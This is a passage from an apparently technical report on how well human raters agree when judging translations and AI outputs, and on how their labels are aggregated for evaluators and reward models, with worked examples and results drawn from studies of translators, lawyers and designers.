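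If rater 2's verdicts are the standard, rater 6 scores 70%. An evaluator that gets 10 of the 70 plain cases wrong but has learned rater 2's taste from earlier work scores 60 + 30 = 90%. It beats rater 6 by 20 points, even though rater 6 gets every plain case right. If rater 6's verdicts were the standard, the same evaluator would score 60%.

So one check is to change the standard. Proietti and colleagues did this on the 376 segments from 2023, using each of three MQM groups in turn as the standard. The table shows each standard's pairwise ranking agreement with the other two groups and with MetricX-23-XXL, another version of the evaluator above.

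| Standard | MetricX-23-XXL | Closer of the other two groups | Further of the other two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| First MQM group | 61.7 | 60.0 | 56.6 |
| Second MQM group | 64.6 | 60.0 | 59.3 |
| Third MQM group | 61.3 | 59.3 | 56.5 |

The evaluator agrees with each group more than any two groups agree with each other. We would expect this pattern if it had learned what MQM raters have in common without sharing any one group's oversights. An evaluator that had learned only one group's habits could not produce it. Part of the evaluator's higher agreement may still come from the tie thresholds.

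MQM raters can share mistakes and conventions, though. Proietti and colleagues left out evaluators trained on the same test sets, but an evaluator could still learn how MQM raters usually work from other years' ratings. If most raters overlook changes in meaning when they see one translation at a time, as Song and colleagues' experiment suggests, an evaluator that overlooks the same changes will score well against every group in the table.

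### Language models that mark errors

Evaluators such as MetricX give a translation a single score, which makes it hard to tell which errors the score reflects. Others mark error spans, as human raters do. In the strongest evaluator in *Beyond Prompts*, three language models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) mark errors independently, and Claude then merges their reports. The researchers at Yandex scored this evaluator and their human raters against the same two experts, on the same 600 English–Russian translations.

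| | Third expert | Three models merged | Gemini 3.1 Pro alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Span F1 | 0.455 | 0.521 | 0.479 |
| Share of the experts' errors found | 46.8% | 60.3% | 45.0% |
| Share of own marks that match an expert's | 44.3% | 45.8% | 51.2% |
| Share of the experts' serious errors found | 65.3% | 82.0% | 67.8% |
| Agreement on the better translation | 75.3% | 69.3% | 74.7% |

The merged evaluator did better than the expert at finding errors and worse at deciding which translation was better. The preferences come from MQM scores, which depend on how severe the errors are as well as on which errors the evaluator finds. On a separate set of 600 translations, the merged evaluator marked 8.1 errors per segment, including 0.8 major ones, while the experts marked 5.6, including 1.0 major. If all the other errors count as minor, major errors account for roughly half of the experts' penalty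 points but only about a third of the evaluator's. The evaluator's preferences therefore depend more on minor errors, which may be why they match the experts' less often. Some of the gap could also be chance, since six percentage points is only 18 of the 300 pairs.

When the experts rated accuracy and fluency directly, the merged evaluator did slightly better than the third expert, with 67.7% against 67.3% for accuracy and 73.7% against 70.0% for fluency. A developer who collected preferences through those ratings would conclude that the evaluator had reached expert level, but would reach the opposite conclusion by deriving them from error marks.

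The lead in finding errors depends on the matching rule. The main figures count two marks as a match if they share even one character. Under a stricter rule that gives credit in proportion to the overlap, single models using the same approach lose far more than the expert does, because they highlight longer stretches of text. Claude alone falls from 0.473 to 0.368 and Gemini alone from 0.479 to 0.396, while the expert falls to about 0.40, ahead of both. The merged evaluator led 0.564 to 0.531 when GPT-5.4, one of the three models that had produced the marks, judged whether two marks described the same error.

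Many of the evaluator's extra marks may be real errors that the experts missed. In a further experiment, experts marked translations alone, then again with the evaluator's report, and their marks rose from 5.6 to 7.0 per segment. They didn't accept all of the evaluator's marks, but the experiment can't separate the errors they now recognised from those they took on trust. Riley and colleagues' reviewers left 13% to 25% of randomly planted errors in place, so some of the increase probably comes from misplaced trust.

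If the evaluator finds real errors that human raters miss, its score will fall most where the standard comes from hurried raters. The researchers also ran it on WMT's 2025 ESA data, where raters mark far fewer errors. For English to Chinese, it found 64.5% of the errors in the standard, while a second human rater found 15.5%. But only 9.2% of its marks matched anything in the standard, so its span F1 was 0.161, just below the human's 0.167. For Czech to German, its span F1 was higher than the human's, at 0.304 against 0.272. These figures can't show whether the unmatched marks were false alarms or errors that the WMT raters missed.

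### Mixed results across languages

*Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* tests language models on many more languages. Almaghout and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash and three open-weight models mark errors using instructions adapted from the human guidelines. They then replaced one human rater at a time with each model and compared the resulting Krippendorff's alpha for the scores with the alpha between the humans. The table counts the cases where the difference was statistically significant. In the WMT data, each case is one language pair in one subject area.

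| | Web pages, MQM (70 cases): model higher | Web pages, MQM: humans higher | WMT 2025, ESA (44 cases): model higher | WMT 2025, ESA: humans higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25 | 7 | 8 | 20 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 25 | 11 | 3 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 10 | 18 | 6 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3 | 55 | 3 | 28 |

On the web pages, Gemini beat the human figure more than three times as often as it fell short. But 20 of its 25 wins were in language pairs without English, where the human raters agreed least. For English to Hindi and English to Thai, where Almaghout and colleagues suspect that one round of human marking went wrong, Gemini agreed much more with one round than with the other. In such a case, beating the human figure mostly shows that the figure was bad. The researchers suggest using models to find faulty rounds.

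The models did worse at locating errors. In the WMT 2025 data, span F1 was 0.45 between two humans and 0.30 or 0.31 between each model and the humans. Almaghout and colleagues report a similar gap in WMT's own comparison of evaluators that year, where the best evaluators scored 9% to 13% when WMT counted highlighted characters, against 47% for human raters. The models in the Apple study also had no worked examples, whereas the Yandex researchers used stronger models and gave them two carefully chosen examples, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

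The models' most serious failure was on English to Egyptian Arabic, where most of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic instead. The instructions required a score of zero for these, a clear standard that had nothing to do with taste, and the human raters agreed closely because they followed it. The models had the same instruction but gave these translations high scores because the meaning was right, so their alpha with the humans was negative.

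### Testing whether a model can replace a rater

A higher average doesn't settle whether a developer may use a model in place of a rater, because the lead could be due to chance. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a statistical test for that decision. It needs at least three human raters and typically 50 to 100 items that they have all judged. It works as follows:

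1. Set one rater aside. On each item, measure how well that rater matches the remaining raters and how well the model matches them. For preference labels, this is the share of the remaining raters who gave the same label.
2. Count how often the model matches them at least as well as the rater does, and how often the rater matches them at least as well as the model does. Items on which they do equally well count for both.
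3. Test whether the model's share is higher than the rater's share minus an allowance, which reflects how much cheaper the model is. Calderon and colleagues recommend 0.2 when the raters are experts and 0.1 when they are crowd workers.
4. Repeat this for every rater, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose that, out of 100 segments, the model matches the others better on 25, the expert matches them better on 30, and the two tie on 45. Counting ties for both, the model's share is 0.70 and the expert's is 0.75. The shortfall of 0.05 is significantly smaller than the allowance of 0.2 (p ≈ 0.02 before the correction), so the model can win against this expert while being slightly worse. A pass therefore means the model is good enough for its price, which is a weaker claim than that it matches an expert.

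Low agreement makes this test hard to pass. If the remaining raters often contradict each other, whether the model or the excluded rater matches them is largely luck. Suppose the model now does better on 40 segments, the expert on 45, and they do equally well on only 15. The shortfall is still 0.05, but the results vary more from segment to segment, so p rises to about 0.054 and the model no longer wins. Calderon and colleagues see some value in this, because a failure may alert researchers to unclear guidelines or unsuitable raters. But because low agreement can cause a failure, failing the test doesn't show that the model is worse than the experts.

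One of the ten data sets consists of expert preferences between chatbot conversations, where two experts agreed 66% of the time. GPT-4o, the best of the six models, had a 77% chance of doing at least as well as a randomly chosen expert, but none of the six won against any expert in the main test. The data set has only about 80 conversations per expert, which makes the test even harder to pass.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) introduces a successor that doesn't require the same raters to judge every item. The test repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. The model passes if alpha reliably stays within a margin of its original value. By default, the margin is a tenth of the distance between the human alpha and 1, so it grows as the humans agree less.

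In this version, low agreement can make the test too easy. If random labels replace one of three raters, only one of the three pairs of raters is still two humans, so alpha falls to about a third of its value. A human alpha of 0.6 drops by 0.4, ten times the margin of 0.04. A human alpha of 0.1 drops by only about 0.07, which is within the margin of 0.09. In simulations, random labels began to pass once the human alpha fell below 0.1, and Omar and colleagues advise against using the test below 0.2. Most of their data sets of preferences between AI outputs are below that threshold. The professional translators in the study by Song and colleagues were just above it, with alphas of 0.22 to 0.36 for verdicts on which translation was better.

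The test works well when raters agree closely and the right answers are known. On a set of labelled photographs on which human raters had an alpha of 0.88, nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average rater, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

Both tests treat the human raters' judgments as the only evidence of what is right. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for labels such as preferences, a model that always reproduces the majority vote gets the best possible score on their measure for comparing models. A model therefore scores lower when it spots a mistranslation that all three raters missed.

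### What the human figure says about the ceiling

These comparisons confirm that an automatic evaluator can exceed the agreement between human raters. On the 376 English–German segments, MetricX-23-XXL matched the second MQM group on 64.6% of pairs, while no other group of raters matched it on more than 60.0%. A perfect predictor would do at least as well as MetricX, so the ceiling on that test is at least about 64.6%, allowing for chance and the fitted tie threshold. A higher-scoring evaluator would raise that minimum, but its score would not show how much higher the ceiling is.

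Human agreement is more useful as a lower limit. A model that scores below the human figure, as all four models did on Egyptian Arabic, can certainly still improve. Above that figure, a further gain could mean that the evaluator judges translations better or that it agrees more closely with one set of raters, and the same labels can't show which. To keep progress measurable, Proietti and colleagues suggest harder test sets and several annotations per translation, from which raters could reach a consensus.

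## Combining several experts' judgements into one label

When several experts have judged the same translations, a developer who wants a single label needs a rule for combining, or aggregating, their judgements. Each rule suits a particular cause of disagreement and can pick the worse translation if the experts disagree for another reason.

### When the vote and the mean disagree

Suppose three raters mark errors in two translations of the same sentence and arrive at these penalties:

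| | Translation A | Translation B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 1 | 2 | A |
| Rater 2 | 1 | 2 | A |
| Rater 3 | 5 | 0 | B |
| Mean | 2.33 | 1.33 | B |

A majority vote favours A by two to one, while the mean favours B.

A majority vote ignores how strongly each rater prefers a translation. It works if raters are usually right and make unrelated mistakes. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) adds that they should be about equally accurate. If each rater has a 70% chance of choosing the better translation, a majority of three raters chooses it 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. But if the worse translation contains a subtle change of meaning that most raters overlook, each might have only a 40% chance of choosing the better one. A majority of three is then right 35% of the time and a majority of five 32%, so adding raters makes the label less likely to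 be correct.

The mean uses the full size of each penalty. It is the better choice if rater 3 found a real mistranslation that the others missed, which happens often even among careful professionals, but the worse choice if rater 3 gave a trivial flaw five points. Both cases produce the same scores, so the scores alone are not enough to decide whether to use the mean.

The mean also depends on the penalty table. If rater 3's five points come from one major error, B wins on the mean only if the penalty for a major error is more than two points, whereas A wins the vote whatever the penalty.

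### Adjusting for individual raters

A developer who suspects that raters use the scale differently can normalise their scores. The usual method is to subtract each rater's average from their scores, then divide by the standard deviation of those scores. This assumes that raters differ only in how harsh they are and how much of the scale they use, and that they all judged texts of similar quality.

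In the example above, subtracting each rater's average score does not change which translation wins, because every rater scored both. Dividing by each rater's typical variation might change it. If rater 3's scores usually vary five times as much as the others', rater 3's five-point gap counts the same as the others' one-point gaps, and A wins. If all three raters' scores usually vary by the same amount, B still wins. How much a five-point gap counts after normalisation therefore depends on the rater's other scores.

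Normalising scores can change a ranking considerably. Freitag and colleagues list both raw and normalised results from WMT's 2020 Chinese–English campaign, where crowd workers had judged different documents for different systems. On the raw averages, DeepMind's system came first and VolcTrans fifth. After normalisation, VolcTrans came first and DeepMind's system sixth. When professionals later scored the translations with MQM, VolcTrans was the best of the machine systems and DeepMind's was sixth, so normalisation seems to have improved the placement of these two. The campaign's ranking as a whole still disagreed with the professionals' after normalisation.

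Other methods estimate how often each rater is wrong. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed one for patient records, where different observers may record different answers and nobody knows the true one. It works roughly like this:

1. Guess the true label of every item, for example by majority vote.
2. Estimate how often each rater gives each wrong answer, treating those guesses as the truth.
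3. Guess the labels again, giving more weight to raters who seem more accurate.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the results settle.

Suppose the method estimates that one rater is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time. The first prefers translation A, and the other two prefer B. If the translations were equally likely to be better beforehand, the odds are 9 to 2.25 in favour of A, which is a probability of 80%, so the combined label is A even though most of the raters preferred B.

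However, the method has no true labels to check raters against, so it estimates their reliability from how well they agree with each other. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* calls this "a popularity contest for labels". If four translators usually overlook changes in meaning and a fifth catches them, the method may rate the fifth as unreliable.

*Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) compares Dawid and Skene's method with majority voting in two situations. When there are a few experts among many careless raters, the experts are outvoted in a majority vote, but the method identifies them. When some raters are expert in only one type of item, the method also gives their labels heavy weight on the other type and gets those items wrong, while majority voting remains fairly accurate. Translators may resemble the second case,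 since some notice inaccuracy more and others notice awkward style more.

Freitag and colleagues suggest that a model of rater behaviour could reduce the effect of differences between their professional raters, especially in larger pools. Such a model would still assume that each item has one correct label. *STABLEVAL* (2026) estimates raters' reliability to rank AI systems, and carries any uncertainty about an item into the ranking instead of settling on one label. This avoids false certainty about single items, but still assumes that each has one correct answer.

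### How many raters an average needs

Averaging more raters' scores makes the result more reliable, but the gains shrink quickly. Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between the translations rather than from the raters. Suppose differences between translations contribute 1 unit of variance and a single rater's random deviations contribute 3. One rater's reliability is then 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.25. Averaging three raters' scores cuts the random part to 1 unit, so reliability rises to 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5. With twelve raters, the random part is 0.25 and reliability is 0.8.

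The Spearman–Brown formula, which two psychologists published independently in 1910, gives the result for any number of raters $k$ and any single-rater reliability $r$:

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

*Beyond Prompts* estimates that getting one judgement from a professional linguist on each of 10,000 translations costs about $48,920. At that price, the formula implies the following costs if a single rater's reliability is 0.25.

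| Raters per translation | Reliability of the average | Cost for 10,000 translations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | $49,000 |
| 3 | 0.50 | $147,000 |
| 12 | 0.80 | $587,000 |
| 27 | 0.90 | $1.3 million |

Wong and Paritosh (2022) found in *k-Rater Reliability* that the formula closely predicted how much averaging raises agreement, using only two ratings per item. In each of two rounds, 13 crowd workers rated how similar the words in 353 pairs were. Krippendorff's alpha between the rounds was 0.574 for single workers' scores and 0.940 for averages of 13 workers.

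Strictly, the formula applies to the mean of numerical scores and to a measure called intraclass correlation. Wong and Paritosh know of no equivalent for kappa, alpha or majority votes. Song and colleagues' alphas for translators' verdicts ranged from 0.22 to 0.36, so 0.25 seems a realistic starting point, but using an alpha in the formula gives only a rough estimate.

The formula also counts anything raters share, even a mistake, as a difference between the translations. One of the human translations in the 2021 study by Freitag and colleagues was a deliberately loose paraphrase of an existing translation. Crowd workers ranked it fifth of ten, behind two machine systems, although their average already covered 1,418 ratings. Professionals using MQM ranked it third, ahead of every machine system. Freitag and colleagues think crowd workers prefer literal translations because those are easier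 to rate. Hiring more crowd workers would have made the average more precise without correcting that preference.

### Reaching agreement through discussion

Combining error marks is harder than combining scores. Suppose one rater highlights "new crown", another highlights "new crown epidemic", and a third marks nothing. A majority vote on exact spans yields no error, while a vote on each character yields one in "new crown". The developer has to decide which marks refer to the same error, then what to do if their categories or severities differ. *Beyond Prompts*, a Yandex paper, addresses this problem for reports from several language models by using one of those models to merge them instead of taking a vote.

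Even with a good matching rule, voting can discard real errors. In the Yandex data, one expert found 46.8% of the errors another had marked. If each expert had that chance of noticing any given real error, a majority vote among three would keep only 45% of real errors, slightly fewer than one expert finds alone. Keeping every mark would catch 85% of them, but would also keep every false alarm. Some errors are much easier to notice than others, so these figures are only illustrative.

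Experts can instead discuss their marks until they agree. This works well for oversights, because a translator who is shown an error they missed will often accept it. But if the experts have different standards, the label may depend on who argues better, and it won't show that anyone objected.

The Yandex researchers tested whether annotations agreed on by several experts make better examples for an automatic evaluator. They gave the language model GPT-5.2 annotated translations from three sources as examples and compared its marks with those of two experts. Without examples, its span F1 was 0.393. With examples from WMT's 2025 campaign, which the researchers' own experts had converted to the RATE scheme, it averaged 0.370 and was below 0.393 in all three runs. Examples marked by a single expert made little difference. Only the jointly agreed examples consistently helped the model find more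 of the errors, including the serious ones.

The researchers then chose two of the jointly agreed examples to cover as many categories and severities as possible. Span F1 rose to 0.448, and the model found 63.4% of serious errors, up from 52.9%. The WMT examples may have done harm because hurried raters had left many errors unmarked, which would teach the model to overlook similar ones.

The gain may have arisen partly because the experts who agreed on the examples used the same scheme as those who set the standard. On WMT data marked by other people, a similar evaluator gained less from the two examples. With the MQM marks made by professionals, its span F1 rose from 0.477 to 0.500 for Chinese–English and from 0.389 to 0.392 for English–German. Its span F1 fell in all three language pairs with ESA marks, probably because the examples led it to mark more errors and the ESA standard contains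 few.

All three sources of examples helped the evaluator choose the better translation, so annotation quality mattered more for finding errors than for preferences. The experiment also used only two examples in a prompt, so it doesn't show how much a reward model would gain from training on thousands of jointly agreed labels.

### Why system rankings are steadier than labels

Comparing whole systems is much easier than labelling single translations, because many of the errors cancel out when judgements are averaged. Suppose one system is better by 0.2 penalty points per segment on average, but the gap on any one segment typically varies by 4 points in either direction. The better system would score better on a single segment about 52% of the time and on an average over 1,600 segments about 98% of the time, even though the individual judgements are no more accurate.

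Freitag and colleagues estimated how many ratings are needed for a stable ranking by repeatedly drawing random samples from their MQM data. They compared each sample's ranking of the ten systems with the ranking from all the data using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. To reach an average tau of 0.9, at which about two of the 45 pairs are in the wrong order, they needed 951 ratings per system for English–German and 3,720 for Chinese–English, nearly twice the number of segments in the Chinese–English test set. The machine systems in that language pair were close in quality and the raters' strictness varied widely, which may explain why so many ratings were needed.

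The gap between items and systems is clear in the data that Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) collected from 13 professional translators for *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*. For each of 181 documents, three of the translators judged every system's translation. The table gives the average tau between two raters' rankings of the systems.

| | English–German | English–Chinese |
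|---|---|---|
| On a single document | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| On all documents that both raters judged | 0.69 | 0.85 |

Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.29 means that two raters put about 65% of pairs in the same order, while 0.85 means about 93%. The English–Chinese raters agreed less than the English–German raters on single documents but more on the overall ranking. One likely reason for their closer agreement on the ranking is that they had more shared documents to average over. Two English–Chinese raters who shared any documents had about 90 in common, compared with roughly 25 to 50 for two English–German raters. High agreement on a ranking is therefore weak evidence of agreement on single items.

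Riley and colleagues also tested how best to assign translations to raters for this kind of comparison. They simulated many studies by drawing different subsets of the ratings, then checked how often all the significant differences between systems in one study went the same way in another. In English–German, this happened about twice as often when one rater judged every system's translation of a document as when they assigned translations at random. With one rater per document, a strict rater penalises all systems alike.

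Giving each rater equal numbers of translations from every system, but from different documents, helped less. Strictness seems to vary with the text as well as the person, perhaps because some raters are particular about style in certain subjects. Normalising scores helped mostly when the researchers had assigned the work badly, and Riley and colleagues recommend it only weakly. They also warn that a more stable ranking could still be wrong.

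For a fixed budget, rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. Single ratings are therefore a good choice for comparing systems, but they don't show which translations the experts would have disagreed about.

Changing the type of rater can change many labels without changing the resulting ranking. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) used a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons between chatbot responses, each judged by two crowd workers and two experts. On 2,885 of them, the two crowd workers agreed with each other, as did the two experts. Even on these relatively clear comparisons, the experts' verdict differed from the crowd workers' in 23.6% of cases, including 9.2% in which the two groups chose opposite winners. Both groups still ranked the six chatbots in the same order.

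In a second dataset, the people who created a chatbot test and the experts they recruited disagreed on 30.5% of 246 comparisons and chose opposite winners on 8.5%, but again ranked six models identically.

The identical rankings were partly luck. Switching from experts to crowd workers typically changed a chatbot's win rate by about two percentage points, and two of the chatbots in the first dataset were only 0.8 points apart. Jha calculates that those two had a 38% chance of swapping places. The chance that at least one model would change rank was 28% for a ranking of six models, but would be 86% for ten models spread over the same range.

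The aggregation rule also mattered. The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of the 10,461 comparisons, so their "majority" often depended on a tie-breaking rule. Experts and crowd workers chose opposite winners on 2.5% to 29.8% of comparisons, depending on that rule.

*Whose Gold?* has a single independent author, and its comparisons involve chatbots, not translations. The 9.2% also doesn't measure the effect of expertise alone, because two pairs of experts would sometimes choose opposite winners too. Still, the study shows that a ranking can stay stable while many labels change.

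This matters for reward models because developers train them on individual comparisons, not on system averages. Random errors may still average out over many comparisons, but a group's consistent preference, such as one for literal translations, does not. Jha expects reward models to inherit differences between groups but did not train any. The study tested three language models as automatic evaluators, and all three agreed with the crowd workers' majority more often than with the experts', by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points.

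### Keeping the spread of labels

Developers can also keep all the labels. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) argues that much of what researchers treat as noise is legitimate variation, because some items are ambiguous, some questions are subjective and some have several acceptable answers. She separates this variation from errors such as lapses of attention. Taking a majority vote or discarding disputed items assumes that each item has one right answer. Discarding items also wastes data, and Plank cites work in which doing so made a model perform worse.

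Plank describes several ways to use the full set of labels. A developer can train on every rater's label separately, or turn the labels into shares, so that two votes for A and one for B become 67% and 33%. A developer can also train on the majority label and the shares together. Plank notes that most studies of these methods still test them against a single correct label, which gives a model no credit for predicting that raters will be divided.

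Taking a vote before training a reward model exaggerates how certain the raters are. If 70% of raters prefer one kind of translation to another and the developer trains on their separate labels, the model's scores for the two kinds are about 0.85 apart. If the developer first takes the majority of three raters on each pair, the preferred kind gets 78.4% of the labels and the gap grows to 1.29. Training towards the reward will then push harder for the preferred kind, even though the raters' preferences are no stronger.

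Plank's argument applies only partly to translation errors. When two of three raters overlook a mistranslation, a label of "33% error" makes their oversight look like a difference of opinion. Plank acknowledges that separating errors from real variation is still an important challenge, and asks researchers to publish each rater's labels along with details such as who the raters were and how long they took. A developer could then check whether the raters who left a phrase unmarked had also rushed.

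Such data are still scarce. Jha considered four datasets of preferences between AI outputs and had to drop two, because one had a single rater for each conversation and the other contained combined scores with no record of who gave them.

### What a reward model computes from pooled preferences

Even if a developer keeps every label, standard reward-model training combines them into one score for each output. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out how the labels are combined when the training data omits something that affects preferences, such as who the rater is. With unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, Bradley–Terry training ranks outputs by their Borda count, which is the average share of raters who prefer an output to each alternative.

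The first example has only two translations, so the Borda count gives the same answer as a majority vote, and a reward model trained on the three raters' preferences would score A higher. A model trained to predict their penalty points would learn the averages and score B higher. A developer who collects preferences instead of scores is therefore choosing a majority vote over the mean, perhaps without realising it.

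With more than two translations, the Borda count can also choose a translation other than the one most raters rank first. In the earlier example, A is accurate but stiff, while B and C read better but contain errors. B would win the Borda count if sixty per cent of raters ranked them A, B, C and the other forty per cent ranked them B, C, A.

| | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average |
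|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A reward model can rank output B first even when most raters prefer A to both B and C, because everyone prefers B to C. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a review of methods for combining preferences, lists this as a known failure of the Borda count. It also notes that the comparison with voting is imperfect, because a language model has no fixed list of candidates. It can produce endless outputs, which change as training continues.

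Raters who understood the rule could exploit it. If the sixty per cent falsely reported that they preferred C to B, A would average 60%, C 50% and B 40%, and A would come first. Professional translators judging news articles for a test have little obvious reason to do this, but raters with a stake in the outcome might.

The Borda count also gives little weight to strong preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthier families and slightly prefer not to read about grants for low-income students, but a few badly need that information. Training on pooled preferences teaches the chatbot to leave it out, although including it would do more good on average. A translation client might face the same problem if most raters slightly prefer a smoother version and only a few recognise that it changes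 a dosage.

Pooled training ranks outputs by their average value if the disagreement behaves like random noise that affects every output in the same way. Translators' disagreements probably don't fit that condition well, because some translations, such as stiff but accurate ones, divide raters more than others. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average from comparisons alone, however many there are. To learn how much a preference matters, a developer has to collect other data, such as error severities.

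Their own method trains the reward model to predict a range of scores for each output instead of a single score. They tested it on chatbot preferences that Anthropic had collected under two different instructions, with some raters choosing the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. Relative to the differences between responses, the predicted ranges were much wider when the model was trained on both kinds of label together than on either kind alone. The method therefore detected the conflict between the two standards even though the training data did not record which instruction applied.

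The researchers then ranked responses by the bottom end of each range, which penalises any response that some raters would score very low. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, a standard reward model ranked the harmful response above the safe one 25.1% of the time. The best version of the new method did so 13.4% of the time. Its accuracy at choosing the more helpful response on ordinary prompts was slightly lower than the standard model's, at 66.2% against 68.2%. When that version ranked responses by the middle of the range instead, it put the harmful response first more often than the standard model did, so the improvement came from penalising disputed responses.

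The same caution would suit a medical translation, where a developer may want to avoid any version that some experts consider dangerous. Among the three translations in the table, a cautious developer would choose B, which nobody ranks last, over A, which most raters prefer. The predicted range shows that raters are divided over A, but the developer still has to decide whether the objections of forty per cent of raters should outweigh the preference of the other sixty per cent.

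## Agreement among lawyers, designers and other professionals

Low agreement might be peculiar to translators, because a sentence can have many good translations. If so, it would be a poor guide to preference data from lawyers, doctors or designers. Researchers have now asked members of several other professions to judge AI outputs, so the results can be compared, although nearly every study measures agreement differently.

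### Lawyers comparing legal work

For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 practising lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. Eleven worked at two large US law firms, and the rest came through a data company. The lawyers judged AI answers to 30 tasks typical of large firms, such as analysing a court order or redrafting an indemnification clause. The researchers needed to know in advance which answers should be better, so they prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write at three levels of quality (excellent, good and intermediate), varying how much depth, precision and completeness they asked for.

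On some tasks, a lawyer scored three answers one at a time against a rubric, a checklist that other legal experts had written for that task. On others, the lawyer saw the answers in pairs and chose the better one. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences.

Preferences recovered the intended levels better than rubric scores did. Lawyers who compared two answers chose the one from the higher level 66.9% of the time, while rubric scores ranked it higher 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. A preference took a median of 1.9 minutes, compared with 4.7 for a rubric score.

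About 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on each task. When the researchers pooled the lawyers' verdicts into one ranking per task, its correlation with the intended order averaged 0.91, compared with 0.15 for rubrics. The rubrics seem to have missed much of what separated the levels, because two answers from different levels earned the same points on about three quarters of the individual criteria. Better rubrics might have matched the intended order more closely.

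Translators' verdicts, by contrast, were slightly more consistent when they marked errors side by side than when they only stated a preference. But MQM raters can mark any fault, whereas raters using a rubric can give credit only for what its author anticipated.

The lawyers did not agree closely. A lawyer's choice matched the majority choice of the other lawyers who had compared the same two levels on the same task 66.2% of the time. Two lawyers would agree only about 55% of the time if every comparison divided the lawyers in the same proportion, but could agree up to 66% of the time if the lawyers were unanimous on some comparisons and evenly split on the rest. The lawyers usually saw different answers from the same level, which may have lowered agreement. For rubric scores, Yang and colleagues report an agreement of 0.442 on 206 overlapping items but do not name the coefficient.

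### Choosing the longer answer

The higher-level answer was also longer in 99.3% of pairs, so the lawyers may have been responding to length. To test this, the researchers replaced the weaker answer in 300 pairs with a new one written at the same level but longer than the excellent answer. Twelve of the original lawyers then judged the new pairs. They had preferred the excellent answer 70.3% of the time before the change, and preferred it 43.7% of the time after.

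Yang and colleagues separate the effect of length, $L$, from everything else that favours the excellent answer, $Q$. They assume that being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it:

$$70.3 = 50 + Q + L \qquad\qquad 43.7 = 50 + Q - L$$

This gives 13.3 percentage points for length and 7.0 for everything else. Between answers of equal length, the lawyers would therefore choose the excellent one about 57% of the time. The estimate is rough, with a 95% interval for $Q$ from 0.7 to 13.2 points.

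A longer legal answer may contain more useful analysis, so lawyers' preference for longer answers could partly reflect sound judgement. But if lawyers favour length for its own sake, they share a bias, and a reward model trained on their preferences would learn to reward long answers.

### Designers and a miscalculated ceiling

*TASTE*, whose 0.741 ceiling was mentioned earlier, collected preferences from two groups of five professional designers. They compared posters, logos, social media posts and other images from four image generators. Each group judged different criteria, nine in all, and all five designers in a group judged every pair. They split 5–0 on 17.3% of pairs, 4–1 on 36.1% and 3–2 on 46.6%, so two designers in the same group agreed 57.6% of the time on average.

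The study's figure of 0.741 is the winning image's share of all five votes, although the study describes it as the accuracy of one designer against the majority of the other four. Each designer is therefore counted in the majority they are compared with.

The mistake matters when the vote is 3–2. If we leave out one of the three designers in the majority, the other four split 2–2, so there is no majority to match and the designer gets half credit. If we leave out one of the two in the minority, the others vote 3–1 against that designer, who gets no credit. The average credit is (3 × 0.5 + 2 × 0) / 5 = 0.3, while the study's formula gives 0.6.

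| Vote | Share of pairs | Formula in *TASTE* | Designer left out of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 17.3% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4–1 | 36.1% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3–2 | 46.6% | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| All pairs | 100% | 0.741 | 0.602 |

The correction narrows the gap between the study's own preference model and a single designer. The model matched the majority of five designers on 61.1% of pairs, which the study places 13 points below a single designer. If we score the model against four designers at a time, as in the last column, it gets about 58%, only two points below. But even on pairs where all five designers agreed, the model chose their image only 65.3% of the time, a large weakness that doesn't show in the average.

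Neither 0.741 nor 0.602 is a true ceiling, since a perfect predictor can do better than one designer. Two designers agree 57.6% of the time, which would allow a ceiling anywhere from 58% to 83% for predicting the majority vote of five. The votes suggest that the ceiling is in the upper half of that range. If the designers divided about 70 to 30 on every pair, they would split 5–0, 4–1 and 3–2 on about 16%, 39% and 45% of pairs, which is close to the observed splits.

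Other researchers have correctly excluded each rater from the standard used to assess that rater. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three chief physicians checked AI answers, and the researchers compared each physician's judgments with those of the other two. When those two disagreed, a fourth physician decided.

*TASTE* also concludes that the designers share a weak common taste rather than splitting into camps. The evidence is that majority preferences seldom ran in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. That test would miss a simple split in which three designers follow one taste and two follow another, because the majority would always side with the three and never run in a circle. The designers may therefore want different things, as some translators do.

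### Observable and inferred qualities

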